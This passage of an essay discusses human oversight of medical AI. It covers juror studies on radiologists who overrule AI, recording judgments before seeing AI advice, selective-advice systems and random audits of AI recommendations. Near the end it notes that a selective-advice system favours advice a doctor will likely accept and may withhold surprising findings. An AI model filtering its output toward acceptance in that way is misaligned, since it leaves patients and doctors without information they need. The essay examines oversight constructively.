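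- When the case description didn't mention AI, about 56% of the participants sided with the patient.
- When an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did.
- When an AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed with it, nearly three quarters did.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios report (Bettelheim, 2026), gives the last figure as 72.9%, and 78.7% for the lung cancer case. The participants read short summaries and did not hear witnesses or argue with one another, as real jurors do. There are still few court decisions to compare these figures with.

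Jurors can reasonably be harsher on a doctor who ignored a correct warning, but a doctor can't know in advance which warnings are correct. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 20 of which show real bleeding. A good radiologist dismisses 77 of the flags, two of them wrongly. Those two could lead to lawsuits that are hard to defend, so it is safest for the radiologist to order further tests for all 77 patients, even though 75 of them don't need any. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

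The harm is less visible with guided reconstruction. A doctor who agrees with the AI may have followed its reasoning or may have wanted to avoid the risk of disagreeing, and the medical record looks the same in both cases. A regulator who counts how often doctors accept an AI's advice therefore can't treat a high rate as evidence that the doctors understood the advice.

One expected advantage of having doctors review AI advice was that they would be responsible for it. In April 2024, according to Ashoo, the Federation of State Medical Boards declared physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI, while admitting that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. Bettelheim reports that people consistently consider physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the hospitals that adopt it. The American Medical Association wants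 new laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient. Such laws would reduce the pressure to agree with the AI but, depending on their wording, could also reduce the incentive to check it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is for doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, reports that researchers there found people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Some products already give their advice after a physician has made a first interpretation. Wolczynski and colleagues mention one, ClearRead Xray, which hundreds of institutions use.

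Recording a judgment first may also protect doctors in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of the participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 52.9% did.

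The experiment doesn't establish why. Jurors might value an independent first opinion, or they might just give credit for looking twice. The experiment also measured only how people judge the radiologist. It didn't test whether the radiologist would miss fewer bleeds, and the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions of the story.

Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer. A hospital could save some of this time by asking for a second reading only when the AI and the doctor disagree. But every case would still need a full first reading, so a hospital that bought the AI to shorten readings would lose much of the benefit.

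Telling jurors how often an AI makes mistakes is easy and seems to help too. In Bernstein's earlier study, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with it. This could make doctors more willing to overrule an AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

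Wolczynski and colleagues suggest giving less advice instead. Their system learns how accurate a particular expert is, how confident the expert tends to be, and when the expert accepts suggestions. It then gives advice only when the expected improvement is worth the time a disagreement would take. In tests on real data with simulated experts, this worked better than advising on every case. With fewer interruptions, doctors might have time to examine the advice they do get. However, the system favors advice the expert is likely to accept, so it may withhold a surprising discovery that the doctor would probably reject.

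### The value of occasional checks

Defenders of guided reconstruction can reply that being able to rebuild advice is useful even if doctors seldom do it. Few people read the safety calculations for a bridge, but an engineer who suspects a problem can, and the person who wrote them knows this. A hospital could likewise pick a small share of recommendations at random and pay specialists to work through them properly.

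Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 300 of them wrong. The hospital checks 2% of them, and the specialists catch half of the errors they come across. Each wrong recommendation then has a 1% chance of being both selected and caught, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

If a check takes half an hour, this requires 100 hours of work a year, while checking everything would take 5,000.

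The checks would catch only about three of the 300 errors, so they would do little for most of the patients who received bad advice. They are worthwhile mainly when errors have a common cause. If the AI has misread a drug label, finding one error could lead to a correction that prevents the rest. An isolated mistake would probably go unnoticed.

The calculation also assumes that the specialists are good at spotting errors. If they defer to the AI and catch only 5% of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one error in a year drops to about 26%. The hospital could measure how many errors they catch by mixing known errors into the sample, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. It could also give the specialists the evidence before the recommendation, allow them enough time, and make sure they face no legal risk for disagreeing.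 These conditions are much easier to provide for 200 recommendations than for 10,000.
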